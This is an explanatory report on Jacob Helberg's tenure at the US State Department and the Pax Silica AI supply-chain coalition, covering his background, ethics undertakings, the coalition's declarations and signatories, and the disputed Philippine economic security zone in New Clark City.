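# Jacob Helberg at the US State Department: AI supply-chain diplomacy and the Pax Silica initiative

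## How Helberg came to the post, and what the post can do

Jacob Helberg is the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, the senior economic official at the State Department. He took office on 16 October 2025 and leads Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that the United States launched that December. The AI supply chain is everything needed to build and run AI: minerals, energy, chips, data centres, networks, shipping, and models. No country has all of it. China refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Pax Silica is meant to shift US dependence towards countries that Washington trusts.

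Helberg came to the job from the technology industry and political fundraising, after years of publicly arguing that China's position in technology threatens the United States. The post gives him diplomats, several bureaus and a say in decisions across the government, but other departments hold most of the tools that could make a supply-chain policy effective. Any judgement of his record has to take that into account.

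### Google, a book and the China commission

Helberg grew up in Paris and Brussels, the son of an American father and a French mother, and moved to the United States in 2008 to study international affairs. From 2016 to 2020 he worked at Google, where he advised on global policy, including the company's efforts against foreign interference on its platforms. He left to write *The Wires of War*, which Simon & Schuster published in October 2021.

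The book describes a technological conflict between the United States and authoritarian governments, China above all. The conflict is partly over software and information, meaning the apps and news people see on their screens, and partly over the hardware and networks underneath. A government that dominates the software can influence what another country's public reads, and one that controls the networks can watch the traffic or interrupt it. Helberg wanted Washington and Silicon Valley to work closely together in response. A speaker biography, Meridian's *The Honorable Jacob Helberg*, sums up the book as a case for a "far more muscular American strategy" against China. Pax Silica extends the book's argument about hardware from networks to mines and power plants.

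One problem with the prescription, which Helberg still faces in office, is that technology companies have their own stake in how hard Washington presses China. Some sell or manufacture there, while others sell to the Pentagon and gain from rivalry. An official who relies on the industry for advice needs to know which kind of company is giving it.

His first public position was on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body of twelve members that Congress created to study the national security effects of trade with China. It holds hearings and makes recommendations, which Congress need not follow. Kevin McCarthy, then the leading Republican in the House of Representatives, appointed him. Sources disagree on the year he started. The Milken Institute's *Jacob Helberg*, another speaker biography, gives 2022. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*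 (2026), a dossier by a watchdog group hostile to corporate influence in government, gives 2023, as do most accounts. Both could be right if he was appointed in late 2022 for a term starting in January, but neither source gives an exact date.

Helberg co-chaired a commission hearing on the risks of Chinese technology in the United States. The hearing covered the video app TikTok, which he was already campaigning against. According to the Revolving Door Project, the campaign began in 2022 with a Washington dinner for lawmakers and Silicon Valley figures, and more dinners followed. Helberg spoke to over a hundred members of Congress, and his seat on the commission gave him a reason to visit their offices. In April 2024 President Biden signed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business or face a ban. That month Helberg co-signed a full-page newspaper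 advertisement that called TikTok a Chinese "weapon of war".

POLITICO's podcast note *What TikTok's Washington nemesis is targeting next* describes him as influential in pushing for the law. Both parties backed it by wide margins, so he shares the credit with many others. The campaign shows how he brings executives and politicians together in private, using China as the common ground. In 2023 he made this approach permanent by co-founding the Hill and Valley Forum, an annual meeting of lawmakers with technology and defence executives.

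In the same year he became senior adviser to Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, a defence contractor that makes data-analysis and AI software. Palantir also sponsors the forum. Helberg advised Palantir while sitting on a congressional commission, and the policies he favoured were likely to benefit the company.

### His views on AI, and his turn to Trump

In November 2024, while Helberg was still a member, the commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the crash effort that built the first atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence. The term usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. The recommendation came from the whole commission and was not Helberg's personal plan. Seven months later, in his *Statement of Jacob S. Helberg* (2025) to the Senate, he did not mention such a programme. He promised to build "the rails of a secure technology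 supply chain", which is much closer to what a diplomat can do.

Helberg has been consistent on AI regulation. In an essay for *The Republic*, a journal of the Palantir Foundation, he argued for federal preemption, under which a national law would override state AI laws. He also criticised SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to test their models for safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Helberg carried the same preference into foreign policy. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Nominations* (2025), Senator Cory Booker asked him in writing how the under secretary should shape international norms for AI. Helberg promised a "pro-innovation approach" and said he would resist efforts by China and others to centralise government control of AI. He also said he hoped to build on the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly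 wealthy democracies.

Helberg mainly supported Democrats before 2024, and raised money for Pete Buttigieg's presidential campaign in the 2020 election cycle. He has attributed his change of party to the pandemic, concern about Chinese technology and hostility towards Israel among Democrats. The Revolving Door Project lists 2024 contributions totalling just under $2 million to Donald Trump's campaign and allied committees, including $100,000 from Helberg's consulting firm. The group also reports that he and associates drafted an order to cancel Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump cancelled Biden's order on returning to office, but repeal was already in the Republican platform, so the draft may have made little difference.

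### Nomination and confirmation

Trump announced Helberg's nomination on 10 December 2024. In his statement, reproduced in JNS's *Trump nominee for economic role is Jewish, pro-Israel author, national security adviser*, he gave Helberg the task of guiding the department's policy on "economic statecraft", the use of trade, investment and finance to pursue foreign-policy goals. Helberg then waited ten months to take up the post, and served for a time as an adviser to the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

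The Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned Helberg on 10 June 2025 and voted on his nomination on 17 September, the date on the agenda in Hill Heat's *Votes on 32 Department of State Nominations* (2025). The full Senate confirmed him on 7 October by 51 votes to 47, in a single vote on more than a hundred nominees, so the count is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. Jeanne Shaheen, the committee's senior Democrat, voted against the resolution that bundled the nominations, but in the Congressional Record's *Nominations En Bloc* (2025) she listed him among the nominees she would have supported individually.

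Helberg's post has two titles. The Senate confirmed him as Under Secretary of State for "Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment", but the State Department now uses the shorter "Economic Affairs". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's notice for a February 2026 hearing, *Advancing National Security Through Commercial Diplomacy* (2026), still used the longer title.

### What he had to sell, and what the household kept

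Helberg entered government with a large portfolio. His disclosure form had 1,614 entries for assets and income, by the Revolving Door Project's count, with a total value between $112 million and more than $426 million. The gap is wide because officials report each asset's value as a range.

The credible figure for Helberg's Palantir stock is the Revolving Door Project's, $100,001 to $250,000, which is one of the standard disclosure bands. A figure of $100 million to $250 million circulates online, but it cannot have come from the official form, because the top band on the Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* is "over $50,000,000".

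In a letter of 5 May 2025, the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Undertakings* (2025), Helberg agreed to leave Palantir on confirmation, to sell his stock in it within 90 days, and to stay out of matters involving the company for a year after resigning unless he received authorisation. His consulting firm, Outbuild, had to stop doing business. He and his husband, the investor Keith Rabois, also had to sell their interests in dozens of private funds, fifteen private companies and several hundred listed ones. The listed companies included Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Microsoft, Alphabet, and mining firms such as Albemarle and Freeport-McMoRan.

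The household kept the interests that Rabois had earned through his work in venture capital. Rabois is a managing director of Khosla Ventures and a former partner at Founders Fund, and he holds equity and carried interest (a share of investment profits) in funds at both firms. The companies in those funds include OpenAI, SpaceX and the weapons maker Anduril. Several others are part of the AI supply chain: Crusoe builds data centres, Substrate works on lithography (the printing of circuits onto chips), General Matter works on nuclear fuel, and Mariana Minerals is a mining company. Helberg agreed to sell direct stakes in the manufacturer Hadrian and the space company Varda, but the household still has an indirect interest in both through the funds that Rabois kept.

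News reports, such as Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025), presented all this as Helberg keeping his investments. The fund interests came through Rabois's employment, but this makes little legal difference because federal conflict-of-interest law treats a spouse's holdings as the official's own. An official may not take a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect those holdings. The term can cover a decision about one company or a rule for a small, identifiable class of companies, but it generally excludes broad policy for the whole economy.

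Critics thought these limits either too weak or unworkable. Shaw (2025), in *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy*, objected that the couple would hold stakes in companies that stood to gain from Helberg's work, and that the issue got no substantial discussion at the June hearing. The agreement lists AI software, space technology and renewable energy among the areas of "heightened risk", and Shaheen did ask in her opening remarks how Helberg could counter China in those fields if he had to leave the room whenever they came up. But when she questioned him, she asked about clean energy and the department's reorganisation instead.

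The closest thing to a reply is in the agreement, which records advice from State Department ethics officials that recusal (withdrawing from a matter) would not "substantially limit" Helberg's ability to do the essential work of the post. Helberg accepted a screening process and a ban on sharing non-public information with Rabois. He later signed the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification*, certifying that he had completed every required sale and resignation and had received no waivers.

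That is good evidence that he met the formal terms, but much weaker evidence of how the screening works in practice, since neither document lists the matters from which he has withdrawn. The rule also affects some parts of his job more than others. Negotiating a general declaration among governments is probably broad policy, but helping to choose a company for a loan, contract or industrial site is a particular matter. The risk of conflict therefore grows as Pax Silica moves from declarations to projects.

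### What the office controls

The under secretary works mainly through diplomacy. He can negotiate with foreign governments, direct the department's economic bureaus and ask embassies to press for a project. State Department staff call the bureaus under the post the "E family", and a 2025 reorganisation was meant to enlarge it. Shaheen said at the hearing that at least three more offices would report to Helberg, including those for global health security and for cyberspace and digital policy. Helberg said economic security would be the group's guiding aim.

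To justify that aim, he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States relied on Taiwan for 90 per cent of its semiconductors and on China for 90 per cent of its rare earths and 70 per cent of its phones, tablets and drones. The Taiwan figure is more accurate for the most advanced chips than for chips in general, which many countries make. His larger point was that China had just restricted exports of rare-earth magnets and that this was already affecting car makers.

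On its own, the office can bring governments and lenders together, but most of the money comes from others. SAFE, a Washington energy-security group, credits the office with leading US diplomacy on mineral supplies, including a joint programme called MINVEST. Through MINVEST, SAFE brought together 14 countries and the European Union, which committed to involving their development-finance institutions. SAFE is a partner in the programme and has reason to praise it, but the example fairly represents the office's work.

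Helberg often depends on the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that lends to and invests in projects abroad. It has its own chief executive, Benjamin Black, whom the Senate confirmed in the same vote as Helberg. In his prepared statement, Helberg said he would work with the corporation on supply-chain projects, with the Commerce and Treasury departments on foreign investment in the United States, and with the US Trade Representative on access to foreign markets. He needs their cooperation but has no authority over them.

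Some of the State Department's foreign-assistance money also supports the work of Helberg's office, but a separate under secretary's office runs most aid. When Helberg spoke about new forms of development finance at the Council on Foreign Relations event *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*, Jeremy Lewin appeared with him as the senior official for foreign assistance. Congress decides how much money each office can spend.

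The president and the trade agencies set tariffs, not Helberg, but those tariffs affect the same governments whose help he needs. When Helberg was a nominee, Shaheen asked him in writing how he would win over allies who saw the administration's trade policy as coercive. He replied carefully, listing China's unfair practices and promising closer coordination, but he did not mention US tariffs or address the allies' complaint.

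He does not run export controls either, the rules on which technology may go to which foreigners. The Commerce Department administers most of them, and it can tighten or relax access to American chips and AI models while the State Department is courting the countries affected. His office contributes to decisions on sanctions and the security screening of foreign investment, which several departments make together. The law requires the head of the State Department's sanctions office to report directly to the secretary of state.

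Military protection of supply routes is even further outside his authority. Senator Pete Ricketts asked what Helberg's bureau would do to keep energy flowing to Taiwan during a Chinese blockade. Helberg replied that this would be primarily a military issue and outside his purview. This is a considerable gap in a policy that depends so heavily on Taiwanese chips, and no under secretary for economic affairs could close it.

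The office has few powers of its own, so its influence depends on its holder's standing with the president, the secretary of state and Congress. By December 2026, all three relationships were strained or changing. *Top Rubio aide becomes the latest senior official to leave* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, counted seven high-level departures from the State Department since mid-October. The officials it named included Lewin but not Helberg. One official said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked senior advisers to commit to two more years or prepare to leave. Republicans also lost both houses of Congress in the November elections, so from January 2027 Democrats will lead the committees that question Helberg and write his budget.

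## Assembling the coalition: what governments signed

Helberg assembled Pax Silica by first asking governments only to sign a text of roughly 500 words that created no legal duties. Seven governments signed in December 2025, and about twenty more joined over the next eight months. At the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Helberg described the order of work as membership, then policy, then projects, with working groups to follow as the coalition grew.

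According to a brief by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, the governments Helberg wanted first were Australia, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. He invited them to a summit in Washington on 12 December. Most of them have something that would be hard to replace in the AI supply chain. Japan and the Netherlands make chipmaking equipment, for example, and South Korea makes memory chips. In the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and dated 11 December, Japan welcomed the initiative and backed American efforts to recruit partners.

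### The Pax Silica Declaration

The official text is in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Its opening clauses state beliefs that a government could accept without changing any policy. Signatories affirm a commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. They recognise that reliable supply chains are indispensable, that AI could transform their economies, and that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their security. They also expect AI to increase demand for energy, minerals, manufacturing and infrastructure.

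In the middle clauses, signatories declare a "shared vision" of closer partnership on infrastructure, incentives and investment security (mainly screening foreign investors). They encourage joint efforts in software, AI models, networks, chips, manufacturing, transport, minerals processing and energy. Private companies are to supply much of the money and skill, and signatories support a "shared and trusted ecosystem" of AI developers and vendors.

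The later clauses come closer to policy. Signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. This is probably the most valuable line in the text for a country without its own chips or models, though it commits signatories only to try. They see a need to coordinate against overcapacity (building more factories than the market can support) and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices). They understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure, which leaves each government's rules as they are. They also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices and to build trusted data centres, cables and communications systems.

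The Declaration has no deadlines, budget, penalties or secretariat, and no procedure for joining, leaving or settling a dispute. It also does not define a trusted partner. Because it lacks these provisions, nobody could show that a signatory had broken it. The Declaration does not mention China, although its clauses on overcapacity and dumping match long-standing American complaints about Chinese industry.

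### Two versions of the text

A second, tougher version of the Declaration has circulated. NE Global printed it as the complete text in its news article on the launch, *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

| Subject | Australian government's copy | NE Global's copy |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | No mention | Recalls his call for "a new era of international economic diplomacy" |
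| Dependencies to reduce | "excessive" | "coercive" |
| Overcapacity | "overcapacity" | "state-backed overcapacity" |
| Threats to sensitive technology | "undue access, influence, or control" | The same, "by countries or entities of concern" |
| Networks to build | "trusted" | "only trusted", and free from control by countries or entities of concern |

The tougher wording is much more clearly aimed at China. It probably came from the State Department's website, and the milder wording may be what the other governments were willing to sign, but neither is confirmed.

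The difference has caused some confusion about the Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration*, a copy that appeared on a Lithuanian government site in September 2026. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had posted the same wording within two days of the summit, so the Lithuanian text is not a later revision, though the missing sentence about Trump can make it look like one. The Australian copy differs from these two only in saying that signatories are "cooperating on" investment security rather than "enhancing" it.

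The Lithuanian copy is unsigned and undated, and the usual lists of signatories do not include Lithuania. It is unclear whether Lithuania has signed, so the table below omits it.

### Who signed, and when

| Date | New signatories | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| 13 January 2026 | Qatar | 8 |
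| 14 January 2026 | United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| 20 February 2026 | India | 10 |
| 17 March 2026 | Sweden | 11 |
| 16 April 2026 | Finland | 12 |
| 17 April 2026 | Philippines | 13 |
| 6 May 2026 | Norway | 14 |
| 23–26 June 2026 | European Union, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal | 26 |
| 31 July 2026 | Italy | 27 |

The first row is reliable because the Australian government names the seven signatories. Most of the later dates come from unofficial accounts and could be off by a day or two. Italy appears to be the most recent government to join.

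Accounts differ on the number of founders. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* gives eleven. In *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, Heidlage and Kolluru correctly report that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, but wrongly say the same of Israel. NE Global wrongly counted every government that attended as a signatory.

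The Dutch case matters because ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, is based in the Netherlands. After the summit, the country became a partner without signing. It joined in June 2026 together with the EU, Germany and Greece, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), a Swedish trade-press report based on the *Financial Times*. Membership counts that included the Netherlands from December were therefore one higher than the number of signatories.

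Accounts of the June summit in Washington also differ. European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), dated 25 June, confirms that the Commission signed for the whole EU, while other accounts date the signature to 23 June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted nine new parties. A day later, MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that the State Department had named ten new countries. The table lists eleven new countries for that week, plus the EU. Greece may explain the difference, since the Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica*, a commentary online by 1 June, already listed it as a member. If Greece signed before the summit, the table's count falls to ten, matching the State Department's list.

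Totals for the summer also differ. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), by the Washington technology-policy institute ITIF, gives 25 signatories by August, two fewer than the table. Leaving out the EU and the Netherlands would produce that figure, but so would other omissions. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

Taiwan, the main manufacturer of the advanced chips the coalition is built around, has taken part in meetings since the first summit but has not signed the Declaration. Most signatories have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which makes a joint signature awkward. Canada attended as an observer in December and has not signed either. Estonia became an observer in June 2026, and accounts conflict on whether it also signed.

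American officials first described Pax Silica as a way to unite the countries that are home to the world's most advanced technology companies (The National, 2026), but Paraguay and El Salvador, which joined later, do not fit that description. Other newcomers make sense if the aim is to cover the whole supply chain, since Chile and Argentina have lithium, Kazakhstan has uranium and Panama has the canal. When India joined, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Indian media had at first treated the group as a semiconductor club, although the State Department had always presented it as being about AI more broadly.

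### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, the State Department offered governments a second text, on how to govern AI. Thirty-five countries signed it, more than had signed the Declaration, and a country could sign one without the other. The text is formally titled the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the full wording.

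The signatories set three priorities. On regulation, they support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment", and want companies and citizens to be able to test and deploy AI widely. On cooperation, they plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and will explore exporting "our AI stack" to other countries. On private industry, they want venture capital to move more easily across borders and companies to invest in data centres, computing power and both open and closed models.

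The diplomatic statement reflects Helberg's view that governments should not start with restrictions. It refers to "secure and trusted" AI but does not cover testing models for dangerous abilities or who is responsible when a system causes harm.

MLex summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies "over strict regulations", which is stronger than the text. Signatories "support", "aim" and "seek", but they do not promise to repeal or avoid any particular rule. A government with strict AI laws could sign and argue that its laws promote trust and therefore investment. The statement is better evidence of which governments Washington can unite behind a general preference than of how they will regulate. The State Department still tried to build on it. By August it had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories to choose between American and Chinese AI frameworks, according to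 ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026).

### The San Francisco Declaration

Helberg went back to a smaller group on 15 November 2026, when ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a "Founders Retreat". They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

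The December text mentioned protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure only in passing. The new one describes both at length, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which drew on the State Department's release. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capabilities whose theft, illicit transfer or purchase by a hostile actor could bring a military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or otherwise endanger security. Critical infrastructure covers ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that manage them. The concern for these systems is disruption, hostile control or the exposure of data.

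The signatories also proposed five working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important industries
- supply-chain cooperation
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

The State Department's release uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier texts used "AI". The department adopted the term in October 2026. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the working group on "adoption of SI" in key industries evidently deals with technology that businesses can use now. The change in wording does not widen what governments agreed to.

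The department said in its release that the coalition had turned shared principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline", but that baseline is still loose. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the *Financial Times*, notes that the ten countries have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system of export restrictions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from a small outlet that covers federal agencies, adds that the text does not name China and leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments. A common definition could still be useful. If officials in Tokyo and Abu Dhabi apply the same test to a shipment or an investor, an exporter is less likely to find a gap between them. But that depends on the working groups agreeing on specific items, and the announcement only proposed the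 groups.

The EU, Germany, the Netherlands, the Nordic members and the Philippines were missing, even though the Philippines is due to host a Pax Silica economic security zone. The order of accession suggests that Helberg treated the earliest signatories as the founders and started with them, rather than that the others refused. The ten who signed in San Francisco are exactly the first ten who signed the original Declaration, from the December founders to India in February.

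Europe's absence may also have been temporary. 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later that week. There is no confirmation that they did. Some EU members worried that the American proposals were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology rules, so a delay would not be surprising.

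### A broad coalition with few obligations

In 2022 the United States and a group of allies set up a narrower initiative, the Minerals Security Partnership, to coordinate finance and diplomacy for particular mining, processing and recycling projects. Pax Silica also covers minerals, but extends to chips, energy, shipping and AI models. Canada and France belonged to the earlier partnership but have not signed the Pax Silica Declaration in their own names. Qatar and the Emirates bring energy and capital that a minerals group had less reason to seek. NE Global described the older partnership at the time of the launch as still active and adding partners, so Pax Silica did not simply replace it.

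The narrower design of a minerals partnership is easier to judge, because outsiders can check whether a mine or refinery got its financing. Pax Silica's most easily counted results are signatures, which commit governments to little. In January 2026 a British MP asked whether the United Kingdom would help fund the initiative, and the Foreign Office answered that the country had signed but that "no financial contribution has been made". *Pax Silica a vehicle for vassalage* (Howell 2026), a hostile article on a left-wing Labour site, quotes the reply. Bean reports criticisms that the coalition is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still defends it as well placed for the task.

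Starting with a loose, non-binding text still made sense, because a treaty would have taken years and many governments would have refused it. The EU's accession is the clearest example. France was among the sharpest critics and described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times* that cites Euronews. The Commission could sign anyway, partly because it could say that the text was a political statement without legal force. The loose terms also made room for Singapore and Kazakhstan, which belong to WAICO, the international AI body that China promotes. The Lowy Institute commentary even describes the vagueness as a chance for Australia to shape the rules before they are written.

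This looseness does little harm in minerals, energy and shipping, where more members mean more alternatives to China, even if some contribute nothing. It matters more for protecting technology, because one country that sells a restricted machine or lets it pass through a port can undermine the other members' controls. That work needs fewer governments and firmer rules. The San Francisco group is smaller but still lacks firm rules, and at its signing it did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, which hold some of the technology most worth protecting.

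## From declarations to projects: sites, money and shipping

A Pax Silica project must go through several steps before it changes any supply chain. Officials announce it, and then governments or companies sign a legal agreement that sets out each party's obligations. If the project needs American public money, Congress has to appropriate it (give an agency legal authority to spend it), and the agency has to award it to a recipient. Then the facility is built and starts producing output, such as refined minerals, machine parts or cleared cargo. A privately funded project can skip the appropriation and the award, but it still needs a signed agreement and a finished facility.

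By early December 2026, Helberg's main projects were still near the start of this sequence.

| Project | Latest confirmed step | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Philippine economic security zone | Announcement in April 2026, and a marker on the site in May | Agreement on the zone's long-term terms |
| Pax Silica Fund | Statement in March 2026 that the State Department intended to provide $250 million | Confirmation that the money is available |
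| Panama cargo platform | Call for applications in August 2026 | An award |
| Kazakhstan zone | Plan | Confirmation of an agreement, site and funding |
| Foundry School with Stanford University | Plan | Confirmation of funding and an opening date |

### The Philippine zone

Helberg announced the zone in Washington on 16 April 2026 (17 April in Manila), as the Philippines joined Pax Silica. It would cover 4,000 acres (about 1,620 hectares) of New Clark City, a new city in Tarlac province about two hours from Manila. The Bases Conversion and Development Authority, a state corporation that redevelops former military land, is in charge of the site.

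The hub's location was bound to make questions of American control sensitive. Analysts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Proposed US-led tech hub in the Philippines will secure supply chains* (2026) saw the hub as a symbolic US return to the site of its largest overseas bases. Philippine senators voted down a treaty in 1991 that would have let the American bases stay (Smith, *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*, 2026).

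The April announcement did not settle the terms. In a fact sheet cited in GMA News' *PH, US plan 4,000-acre industrial hub in Luzon Economic Corridor*, the State Department said only that the two governments intended to identify suitable frameworks for the zone's long-term development.

Helberg calls the zone a "forward-deployed industrial base" and presents it as an alternative to China's Belt and Road Initiative, under which Chinese state companies build roads, railways and mines abroad. In his version, the governments supply land and legal certainty, and private companies decide what to build and pay for it. He is particularly interested in parts for robots, such as motors, magnets and precision gears, because China dominates their production. This approach costs taxpayers less than China's, but nothing gets built unless companies choose to come.

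### The dispute over whose law would apply

Helberg gave his fullest account of the zone's legal status on *No Priors*, a podcast hosted by technology investors. The episode came out on 14 May, but he was probably speaking in late April, because he said the announcement was about a week and a half old. In the machine transcript, StationLM's *Pax Silica* (2026), he describes two phases. In the first, the State Department takes custody of the land under the authority it uses to accept property for embassies and consulates. Helberg spoke as if this had already happened, saying the land was "effectively governed by the same laws as our embassies are". In the second, the two governments have two years to negotiate taxes, investor protections and other legal safeguards, which would then last for decades.

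The comparison with an embassy is legally weak. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, embassy grounds remain the host country's territory, although local police may not enter them without permission. The convention also bars a mission from using its premises for purposes incompatible with diplomacy, which would probably rule out an estate of factories.

Philippine officials soon contradicted Helberg. On 18 May he toured the site with Ceferino Rodolfo, a Philippine trade undersecretary, and representatives of 12 American companies. By then he was describing diplomatic status as one of the protections to be negotiated, according to Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026). Joshua Bingcang, head of the bases authority, said the United States had already asked for such an arrangement and the Philippines had refused.

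Reporters also asked Bingcang about an April *Wall Street Journal* article that said the hub would operate under US common law and American staff would have diplomatic immunity. "That's their request, but we did not agree to that," he replied, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH rejects US bid for diplomatic immunity*. He said the project would be an ordinary business contract under two Philippine laws, the Investors' Lease Act and the law that gives the bases authority its powers. He added that anything beyond that would be illegal and could stop the project before work began.

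On 25 May Helberg denied on X that the United States had sought diplomatic immunity. He said that reports had taken his remarks out of context and that Washington wanted predictable rules for investors. A State Department spokesperson later declined to explain why his account differed from the Philippine one.

The Philippine account is better supported. Helberg may be right that Washington never sought immunity for individual Americans, but he had publicly compared the zone's legal status to an embassy's. Bingcang also described the US request openly during Helberg's visit, despite having good reason not to embarrass a guest.

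Manila appears to have prevailed. Pacific Forum's *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the economic anchor of the US Philippine alliance* (2026), an August brief, reports an agreement that the zone will operate without diplomatic immunity or extraterritoriality (exemption from local law). It also lists a two-year rent-free period for planning and notes that Philippine law now allows foreign investors leases of up to 99 years. The rent-free period is probably the two-year window Helberg described. If it began with the announcement, it will end in April 2028.

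Helberg reasonably wanted investors' money to be safe when either country changed its government, because a chip or robotics plant takes years to pay for itself. The Manila Bulletin editorial *High price of certainty in New Clark City* (2026) called the American demands extreme but argued that they showed how much the Philippines still had to do to attract leading technology companies. A 99-year lease secures the land but does not stop a later government from changing taxes or permits, so the unsigned framework still matters to investors.

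### Still no agreement or confirmed tenant

In late May the United States expected to reach a deal soon, according to *US, Philippines on Cusp of Deal on Economic Security Zone* (QOSHE, 2026), a copy of an article in *The Diplomat*. (The article gives the zone's size as 1,260 hectares, which looks like an error for 1,620.) Six months later, after President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. met President Trump in Manila on 17 November, Marcos and the US ambassador said they still had not signed the framework (Docot, *Marcos*, 2026).

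Marcos had said beforehand that the zone was not on the agenda, so the missing signature does not mean talks broke down that day. Philippine trade officials were still aiming to sign by the end of the year, and Smith confirmed on 23 November that the terms remained unsettled. The White House announced a cloud-computing partnership with the Philippines during the trip, but it is separate from the zone.

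Companies have been cautious too. Helberg and the Philippine trade department reported that by May more than 20 American investors had expressed interest, in fields such as robotics, electronics, renewable energy and water management. Helberg expected factory construction to follow within about a year of their site inspections, but would not set dates before the governments had an agreement. Jeffrey Bean, the analyst who has defended Pax Silica as well placed for its task, pointed out that no company had publicly committed. In ORF America's *Bean on U.S. plans to build Pax Silica AI hub* (2026), he concluded that companies were probably still evaluating the site.

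There is still no confirmed tenant, construction contract or building work. The marker that Helberg and his hosts unveiled in May is the only physical sign of the project.

### The case for jobs and industry

The Philippines has good reasons to want the zone. It already has an electronics industry, and it could earn more from the minerals it exports by processing them at home. Chinese pressure in the South China Sea also gives it a security reason to work more closely with Washington. The Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right* argues that much of Southeast Asia now depends heavily on Chinese capital and technology. The Philippines depends on them less, so its factories could more credibly sell to American defence companies that need parts from allied countries.

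Forecasts for jobs and investment vary widely. *Pax Silica*, a commentary by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, projects $40 billion to $70 billion in investment and more than 130,000 jobs once the zone is fully developed. The Philippine ambassador to Washington forecast up to 300,000 jobs by 2027, according to Oliquino (2026) in *Pax Silica in New Clark City Could Create 300,000 Jobs for Filipinos*. That figure is not believable for a site with no agreement and no construction. PwC's lower jobs figure is possible over a longer period, but nobody can test it until companies say what they will build.

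The type of job matters as well as the number. More than 1.9 million Filipinos worked in call centres and other outsourced business services in 2025, and AI is already changing that work. Chip and robotics plants need different skills, so they would not automatically employ people who lose office jobs. Smith wants the government to say which companies will hire and who will pay for training. He also cites the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, which argues that hosting foreign factories is different from building a domestic industry. If tenants import their machines and most of their components, the country could gain wages and rent but few domestic companies.

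### Land, water and the protests

Farmers' organisations began opposing the zone in April, fearing that it would take farmland and displace rural communities. Environmental groups added objections about water, electricity and mining. The fullest statement of their case is *Pax Silica and the Cost of "Progress"* (2026), a brief by the Center for Environmental Concerns, a Philippine campaign group. It mainly argues that the damage would extend well beyond the zone, because supplying the factories could mean more mines, power stations and transmission lines across the country. The group therefore wants a national assessment of the whole chain from mine to waste dump, and argues that making each factory obey the zone's rules would not be enough.

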